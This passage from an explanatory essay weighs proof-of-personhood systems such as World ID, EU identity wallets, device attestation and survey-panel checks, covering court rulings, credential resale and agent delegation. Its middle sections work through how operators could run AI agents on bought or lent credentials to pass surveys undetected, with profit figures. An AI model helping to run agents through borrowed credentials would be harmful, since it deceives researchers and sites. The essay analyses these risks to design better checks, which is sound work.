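World appealed, and said it had deleted the plain-text codes in May 2024, when it moved to secure multiparty computation. In such a system, several organisations each hold a random-looking piece of every code and compare codes jointly, without any of them seeing a whole one. DL News' *Sam Altman’s World pauses operations in Germany as company overhauls iris-scanning stations* reports that World's representative did not know how many plain-text codes it had deleted. Catalan News' *Iris scanning crypto project Worldcoin ordered to delete all collected data* quotes World as calling its product "anonymous by design", but for almost ten months the product included a readable database of features that people can't change.

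Other cases concerned consent, because World had given its cryptocurrency to people who enrolled. Campaigners argued before the High Court of Kenya (2025) that the payments had induced vulnerable people to hand over sensitive data. World's companies replied that people had taken part voluntarily and understood what they were doing. The court ruled for the campaigners and, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Declares Worldcoin’s Activities Illegal, Orders Biometric Data Deletion*, gave the foundation seven days to delete the data under official supervision. The Katiba Institute, which brought the case, later welcomed the deletion.

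The Philippine privacy commission halted World's operations in 2025, also over payments. GMA News' *NPC orders Tools for Humanity to stop operations over data privacy concerns* reports that the commission called iris scanning "excessive and not necessary" for proof of humanity. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner had similarly judged it unnecessary in 2024. In response to the Philippine order, the company's local operator said it doesn't store, sell or buy biometric data, according to Daily Tribune's *Tech firm to appeal NPC privacy order* (2025).

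The objection that iris scans are unnecessary is convincing if a site only needs to check that a visitor is human. It is weaker if the site needs to stop one person from enrolling repeatedly, because there is no worldwide register of identity documents to check for duplicates. A single country with good identity papers could prevent repeat enrollment without iris scans.

### Wallets, devices and survey panels

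Government wallets start from those papers. A 2024 EU regulation requires every member state to offer residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, though using one is voluntary. Holders can use the app to prove a single fact about themselves, such as being over 18, and may use a pseudonym wherever the law doesn't require their real identity.

A wallet isn't automatically a personhood credential in Adler and colleagues' sense. The regulation doesn't limit a person to one pseudonym per site, so someone might open many accounts. The common technical formats also attach an ordinary digital signature to each credential. If the phone shows two sites the same signature, the sites can match their records. Governments can issue batches of single-use copies to prevent that, but a government that kept a record of the copies could still recognise one if a site passed it back. A zero-knowledge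 proof would prevent both kinds of matching.

Device attestation verifies that a device is genuine. A phone, for example, has a chip holding a key that the manufacturer's server can recognise. Apple devices have been able to obtain anonymous tokens this way since 2022, and some sites accept them in place of a CAPTCHA. Attestation only weakly limits how many accounts one person can hold, because someone with a hundred phones can get a hundred devices approved. An agent can also run on its owner's genuine laptop. In 2021, Cloudflare tried a version in which users touched a hardware security key, and it admitted that a toy drinking bird able to press the sensor would pass.

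Survey companies check both people and accounts. Prolific, for example, asks participants for an identity document and a selfie. Adler and colleagues point out that AI can fake a picture of someone holding a driving licence, and that criminals can buy real photographs of people with their passports. Also checking payment details and past behaviour makes it harder to join a survey panel repeatedly.

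| System | What someone or something checks | What limits one person's accounts | What the site or researcher learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| World ID, Orb level | Face and irises, in person | Comparison with everyone enrolled | That a holder enrolled, plus a token for that service |
| EU wallet | Official identity | Nothing, if the site accepts pseudonyms freely | The facts the holder agrees to share |
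| Device attestation | Genuine hardware | The cost of devices | That the device is genuine |
| Panel identity check | Usually a document and a selfie | The panel's own records | Usually a participant number |

### Who writes after enrolment

All four systems make their check before the holder writes anything. If a forum requires a credential from everyone, every account has one, whether a person or a model writes its posts. Within that forum, the likelihood ratio for having a credential is therefore 1, so the credential doesn't help a moderator judge who or what wrote a suspicious post.

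Researchers who examined the ChatGPT histories of verified survey workers found that the chatbot had contributed to some of their answers, even though the workers were real people with real accounts. Adler and colleagues give a more serious example, in which a man hands his only verified dating profile to an AI agent and tells it to swindle people. The credential doesn't stop him, but it does keep him from running the swindle through 500 profiles at once.

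That protection depends on how many people give their credentials away. If 1% of World's 17.9 million members did so, operators would have 179,000 verified accounts on any site that allowed one per person. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people pass the check and then hand the account to a machine. CAPTCHA-solving services already work this way, paying people a fraction of a cent per puzzle.

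People have already begun trading credentials. In May 2023, before World ID's public launch, cryptocurrency news outlets reported that buyers in China were paying around $30 or less for identities enrolled in poorer countries. The company behind World ID acknowledged several hundred cases in which people had enrolled for money and their credentials had gone to someone else's app.

### Making a borrowed credential less profitable

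Whether a $30 credential is worth buying depends on what the buyer can do with it. Westwood's survey agent cost about five cents per questionnaire, and a standard survey paid $1.50, so a buyer whose agent went undetected would make about $1.45 per survey and recover the $30 after 21 surveys.

If the panel allows five surveys a day per credential, the buyer needs five days to earn back the credential's price and could make about $218 in a month before subtracting that price. If the credential also expires after three days, the buyer can earn at most $21.75 and loses money. Rate limits and expiry dates therefore work best together, because a rate limit alone only delays the profit, and a buyer with a short-lived credential but no rate limit could still complete hundreds of surveys.

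If a credential required repeated checks, a seller who could renew it in two minutes might still rent it out for $5. But the seller would have to come back for each check, and could then demand more money or walk away. Honest holders would have to come back too. A daily face check may be reasonable for someone who approves bank transfers, but most people wouldn't put up with it to comment on recipes.

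Repeated checks also help against theft. If a thief takes over an account at a random moment, the next check is on average half an interval away, which is 12 hours with daily checks and 15 days with monthly ones.

Those are the settings in World's newest product, World ID for Zoom. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) reports that it went on general sale to companies on 18 October 2026. The product compares the Orb's original image of an employee's face with a live selfie and with frames from the video call. If all three match, a badge appears on the employee's picture. One check keeps the badge active for 24 hours by default, and employers can extend that to 30 days.

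World promotes the product with the case of Arup, an engineering firm where an employee transferred $25.6 million in 2024 after a video call on which everyone else was a deepfake. Matching the face in the call ties a person to the call much more closely than an ordinary credential does. But a badge from an earlier check is weaker evidence about a later call, and it can't show whether the speaker is reading out a chatbot's sentences. The product is also new, and World presented it as part of a set of tools for banks. In *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, Singal (2026) says the tools also include checks on AI agents, but Torpey notes that no bank had been named as a customer.

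### Letting an agent use a credential

Some people will openly want a machine to act for them, and World's AgentKit allows this. According to Quartz, a person with a verified World ID can register one or more AI agents under it, and the agents can then show compatible websites that a real person stands behind them.

World demonstrated the system by offering 500 hats that only agents of verified people could order. The agents found the shop, applied a discount and placed the orders. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans* reports that people in four countries claimed all 500, and that creating extra agents didn't entitle anyone to a second hat.

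The hats were an unusually good fit for the system because the shop cared only about how many each person got. The same goes for concert tickets and free trials. People running a survey or a dating site need to know whether the person wrote the answers, and a credential that covers both the person and their agents can't show that. They would have to ask agents to identify themselves separately, as signed requests allow, and the user could choose not to disclose the agent.

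Delegation therefore needs more than proof that somebody is responsible. *AI agents need authenticated delegation*, a position paper published at ICML in 2025, calls for explicit grants of authority to agents and for clear identification of those agents as AI. For instance, a grant could let an agent buy one train ticket for up to $80 but not post in its owner's name. Such a grant would do much less damage if stolen than a stolen credential would.

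Adler and colleagues expect honest users to adopt such proof voluntarily, which would make agents without it look suspicious. This follows an argument from economics that the best candidates will prove their quality if they can, and that observers will then think worse of everyone who doesn't. The argument works only once most honest people can get the proof, which is a long way off.

### People without a credential

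World has 1.1 million members in North America, fewer than one in 300 of the people there. People are therefore almost as likely as machines to lack a World ID, so lacking one is very weak evidence that an account is run by a machine (the likelihood ratio is barely above 1). A site that required an Orb scan today would turn away nearly all of its human visitors.

Suppose 90% of people had a credential and no machine did. A machine would then be 10 times as likely as a person to lack one. If one visitor in ten were a machine, a visitor without a credential would have a 53% chance of being a machine, so almost half of the visitors that a site excluded for lacking a credential would be people.

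Requiring proof of personhood would exclude some groups more than others. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that around 850 million people have no official identity document and that 3.3 billion lack a digital identity for online transactions. Refugees often can't replace their papers. An eye condition may make an iris scan impossible, and someone in a rural area may live a day's journey from the nearest Orb.

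Supporters reply that credentials could also give more people access. Nearly everyone has some feature that a biometric system can measure, so a refugee without a passport might enrol by fingerprint. Accepting several issuers would give people a choice of method, and a site could require credentials only for extra features and leave its basic service open to everyone. These are good answers as long as sites act on them, but a site under attack from bots has a strong reason to make the credential compulsory and to accept only the issuer it finds easiest to deal with.

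### Surveillance and control

People may also fear that a credential links everything they post to their passport or their face. A well-built system uses cryptography to keep both the issuer and the site from getting the information needed to make that link. But users can't check the mathematics or the servers themselves, and a dissident who suspects a link may stay silent, just as if the surveillance were real. Adler and colleagues recommend published code and outside audits, but these would help experts more than they would reassure the dissident.

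A dishonest site could also exploit the system by telling users that their credential needs renewing, asking for a photograph of their passport and keeping it. If every site used the same login procedure, such a request would look odd.

Cryptography can't remove an issuer's power to decide who may enrol or to secretly create credentials for people who don't exist. A hostile government could withhold credentials from its opponents and then dismiss whatever they wrote as the work of bots. Sites would gain power too, because a ban could follow a person to every new account. This would help stop spammers but would be harsh on someone who broke an obscure rule by accident.

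The main remedy proposed is competition between issuers, and Adler and colleagues suggest that a body with many members, like the one that coordinates internet domain names, could oversee the issuers. Competition is a sensible remedy, but the incentives work against it. Each additional issuer lets a determined cheat hold one more account, and if issuers compared records to prevent this, they would recreate the central database that people had hoped to avoid. People also tend to join the system that most sites accept.

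Consent is least certain where people can't easily refuse. World offers to place an Orb in a client's office so that employees can enrol at work. Whatever the wording of the consent form, an employee whose manager expects a badge on every call is less free to refuse than a customer choosing between two websites.

### Watching the person do it

The surest way to confirm who gave an answer is to watch them give it, as Zhang and colleagues did with their in-person participants. An examiner in a hall can check each candidate against a photograph, take away phones and see who is writing. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants announced in December 2025 that it would end most remote exams from March 2026 because of cheating.

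Supervision can also protect privacy better than a credential. An assistant can confirm that a person is answering a survey just by looking, without a name, iris scan or database. Recognising the same person next week does require a record, though a one-day survey could mark people's hands with ink, as some countries do at elections.

Supervising participants in person adds cost. If an assistant earns $20 an hour and supervises ten people at a time through a 15-minute survey, supervision adds 50 cents per person, before rent and travel. If the assistant watches one person at a time, it adds $5, more than three times the standard survey payment. Supervision also changes the sample, because people who live far away, work long shifts or can't leave home will be missing.

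Supervision by webcam is cheaper, but the supervisor can't see a second screen behind the camera, and software can now alter a face or generate one during a live call. American government guidance on identity checks suggested asking applicants to move their head or eyes to prove that a video wasn't a recording. Adler and colleagues warn that AI can increasingly imitate such movements.

A panel could keep most of its work online and invite a random selection of accounts to an in-person session. If it called in 5% of accounts each month, an account that nobody could appear for would have a 46% chance of being called in within a year. An operator with 100 such accounts would lose about five in the first month. Someone who had lent out a genuine account could still attend, so the panel would have to give a short survey at the session and compare the answers with the account's earlier ones.
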